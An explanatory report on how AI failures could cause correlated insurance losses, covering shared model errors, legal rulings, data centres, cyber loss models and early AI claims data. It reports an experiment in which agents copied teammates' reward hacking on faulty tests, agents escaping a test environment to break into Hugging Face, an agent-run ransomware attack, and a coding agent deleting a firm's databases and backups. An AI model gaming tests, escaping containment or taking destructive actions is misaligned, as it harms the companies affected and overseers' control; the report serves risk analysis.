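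They agree that the market is concentrated. But a few heavy users can account for most of the spending, whereas an insurer needs to know how many of its policyholders use a given model. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that 34.4% of businesses using the expense software Ramp paid Anthropic in April 2026, and 32.3% paid OpenAI. Platforms for running AI agents looked less concentrated in August, when Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) found that 33% of 162 companies mainly used OpenAI's platform, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's.

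So 4,000 firms, or 40%, is a little above the share that pay a leading provider directly. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of insured businesses, and the figures leave out firms that buy ordinary software with a model inside it. Still, 40% is a reasonable estimate of how many firms a fault could reach.

### Why most of those firms might never claim

An AI failure can reach a firm without causing a $1 million claim there. Suppose that 3,400 of the 10,000 firms use the provider, half of them run the faulty version, a quarter of those use it for the affected kind of work, and half of those fail to catch the error. That leaves about 210 claims. The insurer would still have a very bad year, but it would pay about $210 million instead of $4 billion. These proportions are invented, but each represents a serious reason why losses could fall short of the worst case.

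Firms adapt models with their own instructions, data and checks, so a flaw that harms one firm may not harm another. They also run different model versions. Only 46% of OpenAI's customers in the Andreessen Horowitz survey used its latest models, because many thought the older ones worked well enough. But a flaw can carry over from one version to the next, and a firm on an old version may not get the fix.

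A provider can often repair a fault for all its customers at once, which is much faster than waiting for thousands of companies to patch their own computers. But the same central control lets a bad update reach every customer. A repair also can't undo advice that people have already followed. If a model misstated a tax rule for three days just before a filing deadline, many people would already have filed incorrect returns by the time the provider fixed it.

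In the same survey, 81% of companies used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Using several models helps if a company can switch between them or uses one to check another. If it uses each for a different job, a fault in any of them can hurt it. Kharazian reports in *Anthropic's breakout month* that the share of businesses paying both OpenAI and Anthropic doubled in a year to 16%. This overlap may mean that a fault at either provider can affect more of an insurer's policyholders.

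Contracts and the law of causation also limit claims. Each claimant generally has to show that the model's error caused its own loss, which is difficult if an employee reviewed and changed the output. Hill and Pocock warn in *Smart Systems, Blind Spots* that the liability caps in providers' contracts leave the companies that use AI exposed. The caps make accumulation worse in one respect, because more of the loss stays with these companies and falls on thousands of separate policies. Without the caps, the companies could recover their losses from the provider, whose own insurers would pay up to a known limit.

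*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) concludes that accumulation from AI is currently low or manageable through exclusions, because most uses are narrow and the market is young. It predicts that this will change quickly as companies come to depend on fewer providers for more important work. That seems fair, but exclusions protect only the insurers that use them, and most don't yet.

### Different models, similar mistakes

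An insurer could try to spread its business across firms that use different AI providers, much as a reinsurer covers both Japanese earthquakes and Florida hurricanes. That works only if different models make different mistakes.

Computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal idea to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off because its failures are correlated. Developers could in principle avoid correlated failures, since equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, but standard training often doesn't produce models that differ in this way.

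Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349, and compared pairs of models on questions both got wrong. On the first leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

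Models from the same company were somewhat more alike, but more accurate models made more similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. As models improve, errors become rarer, but more of the remaining ones may be shared across models. An insurer would then have fewer claims in an ordinary year and more in a bad one, which would move its losses towards the second column of the table above.

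Random guessing is a lenient baseline, though, because exam writers choose tempting wrong answers, and people fall for the same ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter test on 38 models and ten sets of questions, adjusting for how strongly each wrong answer attracted the other models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged about 0.17 for the pairs of models whose writing had the most similar structure and 0.09 for the least similar. These figures are close to the 0.16 in the worked example, but they describe exam answers, not insurance claims, so they are not suitable inputs for its formula.

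The adjustment helped the researchers find pairs of models that fail together unusually often, but it is less suited to insurers. If every model tends to give the same wrong answer, the adjustment discounts some of that shared tendency, while the insurer still receives all the claims.

Insurers most need to know whether models share more mistakes than the professionals whose work they take over, because accountants also misread new tax rules in the same way as one another. Kim and colleagues cite research on creative tasks in which models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did, but creative writing is quite different from tax advice. Similar errors matter only where many clients ask the same question, such as one about a tax rule or a common drug interaction.

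According to Global Reinsurance, Gallagher Re warned in June 2026 that standard tests of AI models don't assess whether failures would be correlated across policyholders.

### Agents that copy one another

Failures can also spread from one AI agent to another, even if they share no fault at the start. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that only rule-breaking code could pass. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that could see the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

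Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

An underwriter who tested only one agent would see a 7% failure rate and might not realize that a team of identical agents would behave very differently. Correlation here depends on what the agents can see, whereas the formula above treats it as a fixed property of the risks.

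The experiments are weaker evidence that claims could spread between policyholders. Vaid's agents could read one another's work, and companies don't usually give competitors' agents that access. A cheat could spread between firms through shared code or a common contractor, but for now contagion seems more likely to enlarge one company's loss than to create thousands of separate ones.

Not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so it is unclear how often such a chain would start in ordinary business.

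### One legal theory, many defendants

A court decision can also cause claims to accumulate, and asbestos is the usual example. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* in 1973, an American appeals court upheld a verdict against manufacturers that had failed to warn an insulation worker of the danger. Other workers then sued many other companies on the same legal theory. Because asbestos diseases often take decades to appear, insurers had to pay under old policies whose prices hadn't accounted for such claims. The losses helped bring Lloyd's close to collapse in the early 1990s.

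Using different AI models does not protect companies from a legal ruling that applies to all of them. If a court held companies strictly liable for injuries caused by their chatbots' health advice, firms could face claims even if they had different suppliers, different versions and no technical fault in common.

It could also lead to claims on several years of past policies. Suppose that 400 companies have offered health chatbots since 2025, each with $1 million of cover a year, and such a ruling comes in 2029. Under general liability policies, users hurt in each of the five years could claim on that year's policy, so insurers might owe up to $2 billion. Under "claims-made" policies, which cover claims that arrive during the policy year, all the claims might fall on the 2029 policies, so insurers would owe at most $400 million. Insurers turned to claims-made terms, exclusions and specialised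 policies after pollution claims in the 1990s, according to Swiss Re Institute's *Time to build* (2026). Professional indemnity and directors' and officers' policies are now usually claims-made.

The comparison with asbestos has limits. Most AI losses should come to light within months or a few years, though claims over harm to children may come later, because many American states let people sue over childhood injuries after they turn 18. The cause of an AI loss may also be harder to prove, since a suicide or a bad investment can have many causes, while mesothelioma, a cancer, rarely has any cause other than asbestos.

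There is very little evidence on how likely one AI failure is to lead to thousands of claims. Gallagher Re and the AI insurer Testudo report that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but 2021 was the year before ChatGPT came out, so the starting number must have been small. The thousands of lawsuits against Meta over social media show how quickly claimants can adopt one legal theory, but the litigation targets a few very large companies. Asbestos, by contrast, was so costly for insurers because claimants kept finding new defendants.

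### Data centres in the same places

Property insurers face a more familiar kind of accumulation. *Time to build*, the third sigma report of 2026, estimates that Texas and Virginia have over 40% of America's data centre capacity, including planned sites. Developers often build within 10 to 20 miles of one another to be near power, land and skilled workers. More than a quarter of the country's capacity is in areas that could have at least three days of large hail a year. Some campuses, including their computer chips, would cost as much as $50 billion to replace.

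No hailstorm or tornado could hit both states, so the danger is smaller than the 40% figure suggests. An insurer needs to know the value inside the path of one storm, which it can work out from a map. Much of the danger also lies within single sites. *Time to build* cites figures from the insurer FM Global in which fire accounts for 42% of the cost of insured losses at data centres.

The electricity grid covers a much wider area than a storm's path. In February 2021, power station failures during a winter storm cut off electricity to more than four million households in Texas. Data centres have backup generators, but a long enough outage could strain many of those generators at once.

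Shared designs are harder to map. If data centres in different countries use the same batteries, cooling systems or control software, one defect could cause losses at all of them, just as a flaw in a shared model could. Swiss Re Institute also notes that owners often insure the building, equipment and power supply separately. An insurer could therefore have a share in several policies on one campus and underestimate its losses from a single fire.

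Damage to a data centre would lead to thousands of claims mainly through its customers. Contingent business interruption insurance pays for income a company loses because a supplier has suffered damage. Swiss Re Institute says insurers currently offer little of this cover, so much of the lost income would be uninsured. It lists AI provider outages, power grid failures and cloud service failures among the events that could cause correlated losses worldwide. Attacks through shared software could also cause such losses.

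Swiss Re expects AI data centres to bring insurers about $91 billion in premiums by 2030, and it describes even the largest commercial risks as "fundamentally insurable" by private companies. Its claim about insurability is easier to accept for the data centre buildings than for the businesses that depend on them.

### When do many claims count as one event?

An insurer's losses from a shared fault depend partly on how its contracts count claims. Most policies have a limit and a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder bears. Many have a clause that treats related claims as one.

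The fridge maker whose chatbot promised five-year warranties faced about 2,000 repairs at $300 each. Suppose it had a policy that covered the promise, with a deductible of $10,000 per claim. The insurer would pay nothing if each repair counted as a separate claim, because each would fall below the deductible, but about $590,000 if all the repairs counted as one claim. When losses are large, the policyholder may instead prefer separate claims, because a single claim is subject to a single limit.

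In 2003, Britain's House of Lords decided whether thousands of similar claims counted as one under an insurance policy. Lloyds TSB had paid more than £125 million to about 22,000 customers after its advisers sold them unsuitable pensions. No customer's claim exceeded £35,000, and the deductible was £1 million per claim. The policy treated claims as one if they resulted from a single act or omission, or from a related series of them. The bank argued that all the claims came from its failure to train its advisers properly. The Lords held that each piece of bad advice was a separate act, so the bank could recover nothing.

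An insurer could apply the same reasoning to an AI model that gives bad advice to thousands of people, since each answer is arguably a separate act. A policyholder could reply that one faulty program is a more direct common cause than poor training of many advisers. The result would depend on the policy's exact wording, and courts do not seem to have decided this question for AI.

Reinsurance contracts raise the same problem with larger sums. Suppose one faulty model leads 200 of an insurer's policyholders to claim $1 million each, and the insurer's reinsurers cover losses above $50 million from any one event. If the claims count as one event, the reinsurers pay $150 million. If each claim counts as a separate event, they pay nothing and the insurer pays the full $200 million.

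English courts distinguish an "event" from a "cause". In *Axa Reinsurance v Field* (1996), the House of Lords described an event as something that happens at a particular time and place, in a particular way, whereas a cause can be a continuing state of affairs. Releasing a bad update might count as an event. A model's general tendency to invent facts looks more like a state of affairs, so the resulting claims would be more likely to be combined under a contract that groups losses by cause than under one that groups them by event.

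Contracts for natural disasters often avoid part of this argument by setting a time limit, such as counting all the damage a storm does within 72 hours as one event. That wouldn't work well for a model that gave slightly wrong answers for six months. A time limit suits a new legal theory even less well, because the harm may have happened at hundreds of companies over several years, and only the court's ruling happened at one time and place.

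## How does AI change the accumulation of cyber losses?

Long before their customers used language models, cyber insurers worried that one fault could cause thousands of claims. Those customers already relied on the same few cloud providers, operating systems and pieces of code, so an attack on any of these could affect many policyholders at once. AI makes weaknesses in shared systems faster to find and exploit, and AI providers are new suppliers that many policyholders have in common. But companies can also use AI to fix weaknesses, so the net effect on insurers isn't obvious.

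### Four routes to a large cyber loss

Darren Pain (2023), in *Cyber Risk Accumulation*, a study for the Geneva Association, described four ways in which cyber losses build up across policies.

Infrastructure failure is one source of accumulated losses, because an attack on a power grid would stop work at every company the grid supplies. Cyber policies normally exclude such losses, and some also exclude disruption to the core of the financial system, so much of the damage in the $3.5 trillion payments scenario might be uninsured. Policies usually cover a cloud outage, but only after it has lasted a minimum number of hours.

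Losses can also spread through supply chains, because many companies give outside IT contractors access to their systems. In 2021, criminals spread ransomware (malware that locks data until the victim pays) through Kaseya software that these contractors use. The attack disrupted as many as 2,000 businesses in 17 countries.

A flaw in widely used software exposes everyone who runs that software. In late 2021, researchers found one in Log4j, a free component used in many programs. Many companies installed a fix within weeks, but Pain reported that 25–30% of the world was still using vulnerable versions two years later, perhaps because companies didn't know their software contained Log4j.

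One data breach can lead to mass liability claims. The 2023 attack on MOVEit, a file-transfer program, exposed the data of over 60 million people at more than 2,000 organisations. In some countries, a single lawsuit can represent every affected person who doesn't opt out.

An attack that reaches many companies doesn't always cost insurers much. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 of its customers may have received it. Insured losses were only about $90 million. The hackers were spying, and the losses would have been far larger if they had wanted to destroy data.

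### From shared software to an exceedance curve

Insurers typically rely on models from three specialist vendors to estimate losses from cyber catastrophes, according to *Cyber insurance unpacked*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026).

Cyber loss models resemble hurricane models, except that they link policyholders by shared technology instead of geography. A modeller records each policyholder's size, industry, cloud provider and main software, partly by scanning its systems from the internet. Experts draw up a catalogue of possible events and give each a yearly probability. The model then calculates which policyholders each event would affect and how much their policies would pay.

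Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms and the catalogue contains only three events.

| Event | Firms that claim | Average claim | Insurer's loss | Yearly probability | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware spreads through common software | 300 | $700,000 | $210 million | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Main cloud provider fails for three days | 400 | $300,000 | $120 million | 0.5% | 0.8% |
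| Main cloud provider fails for one day | 400 | $50,000 | $20 million | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The last column adds up the probabilities from the top, ignoring the small chance of two events in one year. Plotting it against the losses gives the exceedance curve. The 1-in-200-year loss, which has a 0.5% probability, is $120 million.

Suppose a second modeller gives the malware event a probability of 0.6% but agrees with the first about everything else. The 1-in-200-year loss jumps to $210 million. The event has never happened, and no existing data can settle whether to expect it about once in 330 years, as the first modeller does, or once in 170.

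The real models' results differ at least as much. Pain cites a 2023 comparison in which the broker Guy Carpenter used an imaginary portfolio to represent the whole cyber insurance market.

| Vendor | 1-in-50-year loss | 1-in-200-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24 billion | $33 billion |
| Guidewire-Cyence | $10 billion | $26 billion |
| Moody's RMS | $6 billion | $16 billion |

CyberCube's loss estimate is four times that of Moody's RMS at the 1-in-50-year level and twice as large at the 1-in-200-year level. The 1-in-200-year loss is 1.38 times the 1-in-50-year loss in CyberCube's model and 2.7 times in the Moody's RMS model. An insurer that switched vendors would therefore get different estimates of how much capital it needs and how often it should expect to use it.

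Simon Heather of Gallagher Re, who wrote part of Pain's study, gives several reasons for the gaps. Vendors define events differently, since a ransomware attack on a cloud provider can also be an outage and a data breach. They include different costs, and their results are sensitive to simple inputs such as a policyholder's industry or revenue. The models also leave out many claims under policies other than cyber. In a British regulator's 2022 stress test, such claims, known as silent cyber, made up about 7% of gross losses.

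The vendors' estimates have moved closer together over the years, but Heather warns against taking much comfort from that. Vendors partly recalibrate their models to match insurers' views, and one uses a panel of market experts to do so. When an insurer checks its opinion against such a model, the model may already partly reflect that opinion.

### What the CrowdStrike outage cost insurers

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage, which did not involve a cyberattack, disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and shops around the world.

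Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells cover against outages, estimated that America's 500 largest companies alone lost $5.4 billion and thought cyber insurance would pay only 10% to 20% of that. CyberCube's early estimate of losses for cyber insurers worldwide was $400 million to $1.5 billion.

Policy terms explain much of the gap. Suppose a retailer loses $200,000 an hour for 20 hours, or $4 million. Its policy pays only for income lost after the first 12 hours, and the retailer bears the first $1 million of that. The insurer pays $600,000, or 15% of the loss. Some companies had no cyber insurance, or had policies that didn't cover losses caused by a supplier's mistake.

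The share of a loss that insurers pay depends on how long the outage lasts, so it will not always be about 15%. If the same outage had lasted 40 hours, the retailer would have lost twice as much, but the insurer would have paid $4.6 million, nearly eight times as much. Waiting periods and deductibles protect insurers well only against short outages. CrowdStrike withdrew its update within an hour and a half, although many companies then had to repair their computers by hand.

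The insured share has varied widely in other events. NotPetya caused over $10 billion of damage, and insurers paid about $3 billion of it, mostly under property policies. A partial failure of Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 affected about 70,000 organisations. Currat and colleagues estimate the insured loss at between $38 million and $581 million, so it was highly uncertain even after the event.

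### What Lloyd's expected in 2024

When Lloyd's published *Generative AI* in March 2024, criminals had made little use of language models. Lloyd's attributed this to developers' controls and the high cost of running the models. It expected both barriers to weaken because Meta had released capable models that anyone could download, strip of their safeguards and run on a laptop.

Lloyd's predicted that small cyber losses would become more frequent, severe and varied for 12 to 24 months and then level off as defences caught up. It thought AI would find software flaws much more cheaply and help criminals research targets and write and translate convincing messages. Attacks could then reach a wider range of businesses, including small ones that had not been worth attacking.

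Lloyd's expected only a moderate rise in cyber catastrophes, because AI might help criminals contain their attacks better. Most criminals want money and try not to attract the attention of intelligence agencies, so they keep their attacks contained. Lloyd's argued that catastrophes mostly happen when that containment fails. It treated attacks by states separately, since some of those are meant to cause indiscriminate harm.

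Lloyd's was fairly pessimistic about defenders in the short run. Defenders could use the same tools as attackers, but Lloyd's thought attackers had stronger incentives and fewer organisational constraints, and some old industrial software is difficult or impossible to patch. It also predicted that a few AI providers would become single points of failure. It rated the potential impact as medium to high in a summary table but as very high in the detailed discussion.

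Two of Lloyd's other judgements look worse in hindsight. It considered a sharp rise in catastrophe risk very unlikely without "massive improvements in AI effectiveness", and it thought industry oversight made such improvements improbable. It also set aside the dangers of autonomous AI systems because there was too little information about them.

### What had happened by late 2026

Criminals did adopt AI, much as Lloyd's expected. Currat and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's finding that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89% in 2025, and an EU agency's finding that AI played some part in over 80% of the phishing emails it identified in late 2024 and early 2025. These figures don't show how much extra damage AI did, because they also count attacks that would have caused the same losses without it, such as when a criminal uses a chatbot to write an email he would otherwise have written himself.

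Insurance claims, however, were not becoming more frequent in the main markets, and in some segments they were becoming less frequent, according to Currat and colleagues, who mainly credit better security at insured firms. The average claim from large companies had grown, though. The reinsurance broker Howden Re (2026) found that criminals were naming more victims on the sites where they leak stolen data, but that reported payments had fallen. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* reports that Swiss Re still found few AI-related claims in 2026.

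AI capabilities improved much faster than Lloyd's had thought likely. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown software flaws and turn them into working attacks without expert help. In tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic had already used Mythos to find thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive work. Lloyd's had this sort of oversight in mind, but the restriction limited who could use the model and did not prevent the improvement.

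AI could increase accumulated losses by shortening the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw. Suppose 10,000 policyholders use the same program, its maker publishes a fix for a serious flaw, and half of those still exposed install it each week. If attackers need four weeks to work out how to exploit the flaw, 625 firms are still exposed when the attack begins. If AI cuts that to one day, about 9,060 are. The largest possible loss is then more than 14 times as big, even though the flaw is no worse and firms install the fix at the same rate.

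Supervisors reacted quickly to Mythos. Currat and colleagues list responses from nine jurisdictions. The European Central Bank asked banks to look harder for weaknesses, Germany's regulator set up a division for quick inspections, and Japan's called for faster patching. These measures concern the security of financial firms' own systems, and none involves insurers remeasuring the cyber risk they have taken on from customers. But Currat and colleagues warn that insurers' stress tests may not capture one model exploiting thousands of flaws at once.

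The July *Global Insurance Market Report (GIMAR)* (2026) from the IAIS, the association of insurance supervisors, similarly notes that frontier AI shortens the time needed both to find flaws and to mount attacks, and that cyber events could cause correlated losses in cyber, property and liability insurance. The IAIS planned to examine insurers' AI liabilities, including accumulation, in the report's year-end edition.

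CyberCube argued in June that dependence on the cloud was a larger systemic threat than AI and that companies might be underestimating it, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Cloud risk still outweighs AI as a systemic cyber threat, says CyberCube* (2026). CyberCube's *H1 2026 Global Threat Briefing* (2026) traces how chip makers, cloud companies and foundation model providers depend on one another. Cloud and AI risks are hard to separate because AI services often run in the same cloud companies' data centres. A cloud failure could stop both a company's website and the AI tools it would use to serve customers while the site was down.

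Swiss Re holds that AI amplifies known cyber risks rather than creating an entirely new landscape, according to *AI turbocharging old cyber threats, Swiss Re warns*. Chubb takes a similar view of AI in general. As the patching example shows, amplifying known risks can still mean much larger correlated losses.

### Why cyber insurance still got cheaper

Cyber insurance prices have fallen despite these worries. Insurance Edge's *New Report From Swiss Re Looks at Cyber & AI* (2026) gives Swiss Re's estimate that rates fell by 13% in 2025 and 5% in 2026, which makes the same cover about 17% cheaper than two years earlier. Total premiums have grown by an average of 5% a year since 2022, to $16.4 billion. If premiums rose by 5% in 2026 while rates fell by 5%, insurers sold about 10% more cover for 5% more money.

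The price of reinsurance against major cyber events fell even faster, by 32% at the January 2026 renewals, according to The Royal Gazette's *Cyber cat price plunges after capacity oversupply* (2026). Those contracts predate Mythos. That article and S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* attribute falling prices to the large number of insurers and reinsurers competing for the business.

In July, insurers and brokers told Dyson (2026), a journalist at S&P Global, that prices were still high enough to cover the risk. Lloyd's was less confident. Prices may be high enough for ordinary claims, but a few profitable years are weak evidence that they would cover a catastrophe.

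Losses from a catastrophe would also fall on relatively few companies. Insurers passed between half and three-quarters of cyber premiums to reinsurers in 2022–24, and Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that the five largest reinsurers had 62% of cyber premiums in 2025.

### When no human attacks

Lloyd's had assumed that people direct cyber attacks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face said it had contained the breach. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, and none caused reported damage, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*.

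*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British disputes law firm Stewarts, considers which policies would pay out if such an attack did serious harm. The victim is in the better position. A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access to the victim's systems, whoever or whatever gains it. It would probably cover lost income and the cost of investigating the breach and restoring data, and it might cover claims from customers. Most policies now exclude state-backed attacks, but that exclusion wouldn't apply here, and few cyber policies have an AI exclusion that would apply.

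The victim's customers could suffer too if the platform went down. They would need contingent business interruption cover, which often applies only to certain kinds of supplier or to suppliers the policy names.

The company that developed the agent would find it harder to claim:

- Its cyber policy mainly protects its own systems. It might cover an attack on someone else if the policy includes "system failure", but an agent acting outside the developer's systems may not fit the definition.
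- Its professional indemnity policy generally requires a wrongful act. The victim would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the attack, and an agent's misbehaviour wouldn't prove that by itself.
- Its general liability policy might respond to a claim from a company with which it had no contract. But a break-in may not cause the kinds of harm these policies cover, and some have AI exclusions.
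- Its directors' and officers' policy would matter if shareholders said that managers had misled them about the danger.

An insurer might also invoke the usual exclusion for intentional harm, because the agent's attack looks deliberate. Stewarts argues that intent is a human state of mind and that policyholders should resist attempts to attribute a machine's conduct to them. That seems right if the developer neither wanted nor expected the attack. The insurer would probably have a better argument if the developer had seen its agents escape before and kept testing in the same way.

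If one developer's agents broke into 500 companies, the victims' cyber insurers would pay first and could then try to recover the money from the developer. The developer's insurance would have limits, and some of its policies might not pay. Unless the developer could pay the rest itself, most of the accumulated loss would stay with the cyber insurers.

Criminals can use agents as well, which could weaken Lloyd's argument that criminals keep attacks contained. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig reported what it believed was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. According to Artzt and deVadoss in *Agentic AI and the law*, the agent destroyed a database and discarded the only key, so the victim couldn't have recovered its data by paying. A human criminal who wanted a ransom would have had reason to keep the key. Artzt and deVadoss add that such attacks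 are cheap to repeat against thousands of companies with the same known weakness.

A company's own AI agent can cause a loss without any attack. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, used valid credentials to delete the company's databases and backups in nine seconds. The newest surviving copy was three months old. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) notes that cyber policies are written for losses caused by an intruder, so this loss may not have triggered the cover.

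The policyholder could reply that cyber policies commonly cover losses caused by employees who misuse their access, and that an agent that breaks its instructions is much the same. But an agent that misunderstands its instructions is more like an employee who makes a mistake, and policies vary more in how they cover mistakes.

### How insurers are changing their cyber policies

Reuters found that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing how their cyber policies treat losses caused by AI agents, and were mostly clarifying existing language. One question is whether an autonomous system counts as an attacker under the usual definitions. Liability insurers have moved towards excluding AI, but leading cyber insurers are adding clauses that confirm cover. The clauses state, for example, that a security failure caused by AI still counts as one, and that fraud cover applies to instructions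 from a deepfake. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has described the AI risks in traditional cyber policies as manageable and sees no need for broad exclusions.

Cyber insurers have a commercial reason to prefer clarification to exclusion. If most attacks involve AI, a policy that excludes AI would cover very little, and clients would stop buying it.

The new clauses cover less than they appear to. Infosecurity Magazine describes $5 million policies that pay at most $500,000 for an AI claim, and some insurers exclude AI failures that affect many customers at once. A low sublimit is a crude but effective way to limit accumulation. If one failure hit 1,000 such policyholders, the sublimit would cut the insurer's largest possible loss from $5 billion to $500 million and raise the policyholders' uninsured losses by up to $4.5 billion.

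Sublimits work only if insurers can tell an AI claim from an ordinary one. If investigators can't establish whether a person or an AI agent broke into a network, the insurer may have to pay up to the full limit.

### Could AI help defenders more?

Shared software also helps defenders, because one fix can protect everyone who installs it. Mozilla used early access to Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic's programme for defensive use began with major technology companies and a bank, and had expanded to another 150 organisations by June 2026. Each old flaw they fix before criminals find it removes a possible source of accumulated losses.

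AI could also make security affordable for smaller companies. A penetration test, in which experts try to break into a client's systems, costs $20,000 to $120,000. Currat and colleagues cite a prediction that automated versions will cost almost nothing. Insurers could then require regular tests from small policyholders as well as large ones. This optimism has some recent support, because claims did not become more frequent even as criminals adopted AI.

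However, flaws take longer to remove than to find. Currat and colleagues report that 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw. In the earlier example, suppose AI helped firms patch faster, so that half of those still exposed installed the fix each day instead of each week. If an attack came after one day, 5,000 firms would still be exposed. To get back to 625, half of those still exposed would have to install the fix every six hours.

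Some companies could use automatic updates to install fixes several times a day, but many hospitals and factories can't interrupt their equipment that often, and some old systems no longer get fixes at all. The firms with the best tools will probably become safer first. An insurer might then see fewer claims in ordinary years, while a single attack could still hit many of the slower firms in its portfolio at once.

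Faster patching is also risky because software makers have less time to test each fix before it reaches every customer. A routine update to security software caused the CrowdStrike outage. Spain's central bank responded to Mythos by asking banks for better quality control of new software and quicker responses to flaws, which can conflict.

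## How large are AI losses so far, and can the risk be priced?

Insurers have published many warnings about AI but very little claims data. Allianz is a partial exception. In *AI Risk*, published in July 2026, it described its claims experience as relatively calm and could clearly confirm only a few AI losses, although AI had just become the second-largest worry in its yearly survey of businesses.

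In November, Allianz's corporate insurance arm, Allianz Commercial, announced a longer report on AI claims in *Reported AI losses understate the true risk* (2026). It said AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. The company was tracking claims worth millions of euros, some over road accidents that claimants blamed on defective AI safety systems and others over misleading statements to shareholders. It thought these cases could easily cost the whole industry about $100 million, a thirtieth of what insurers paid for NotPetya.

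The millions of euros are partly a forecast. The German version, Allianz Suisse's *Gemeldete Schäden KI-Schäden spiegeln tatsächliches Risiko nicht wider*, describes them as reserves, meaning money an insurer sets aside for claims it expects to pay. The insurer may end up paying less than it reserved for some of those claims, or nothing.

Allianz Commercial sorts AI losses into four categories, which IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) sets out:

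- In a direct loss, the AI system itself causes the harm, for example by giving wrong advice.
- In an AI-related loss, AI is one factor in a wider business or legal problem, such as a company exaggerating its AI to investors.
- In an AI-accelerated loss, criminals use AI to commit more fraud or more convincing fraud.
- In an AI-dependency loss, something else goes wrong, and the company loses more because it relies on AI and has no fallback.

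The size of AI losses depends heavily on how many of these categories one counts. The last could include a flood that cuts off a data centre. The second shows the clearest growth: shareholders filed seven AI-related class actions in the United States in 2023, 16 in 2025, and 22 in 2026 by August. Those lawsuits are expensive for directors' and officers' insurers, but they concern what managers told investors, so they are poor evidence of how often AI goes wrong.

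### What the surveys asked

AI rose from tenth place to second in Allianz Commercial's survey, *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026* (2026). It received 32% of responses, behind cyber incidents with 42% and ahead of business interruption with 29%. The shares total more than 100%, so respondents could evidently name more than one risk. Allianz Commercial surveyed 3,338 people in 23 industries.

AI can rank second in the survey but outside the top 20 in the claims data because respondents were naming risks to businesses, many of which never become insurance claims. Allianz's chief economist, Ludovic Subran, expected companies that expand their use of AI to run into poor data, trouble fitting AI into existing systems and a shortage of skilled staff. A failed AI project can waste millions without giving anyone grounds for an insurance claim. Close to half of the respondents also thought AI was bringing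 their industry more benefits than risks, and only a fifth thought the opposite.

The main North American actuarial societies asked a narrower question of people closer to the insurance business. *2026 Emerging Risk Survey Results* (Bean and Hall, 2026) reports the answers that just over 100 chief risk officers, chief actuaries, consultants and other senior figures gave in January 2026. From a list of 17 risks, each chose the one that would most affect their own organisation in 2026 and the one that would most affect it in three or more years. Only 8% chose "artificial intelligence adverse outcomes" for 2026, but 27% chose it for the longer term, more than chose any other risk.

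| Employer | Chose AI for 2026 | Chose AI for three or more years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting firms | 35% | 53% |
| Life insurers | 6% | 19% |
| Property and casualty insurers | Not in the top five | 18% |
| Whole group | 8% | 27% |

The consultants were the most worried, but their percentages fit a group of only 17 people, six of whom chose AI for 2026 and nine for the longer term. Leaving them out would cut the 27% to roughly 22%, which would still put AI first. Property and casualty insurers would pay most of the claims discussed here, and their staff ranked AI behind storms, trade disputes, market volatility, cyber events and rising liability awards for 2026, which agrees with Allianz's claims record.

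The survey's definition of the risk included harm to "individuals, businesses, ecosystems, or economies", so the actuaries weren't answering only about insurance losses. A consultant who feared losing clients to AI could choose it as readily as an underwriter who feared lawsuits.

### Four well-known cases

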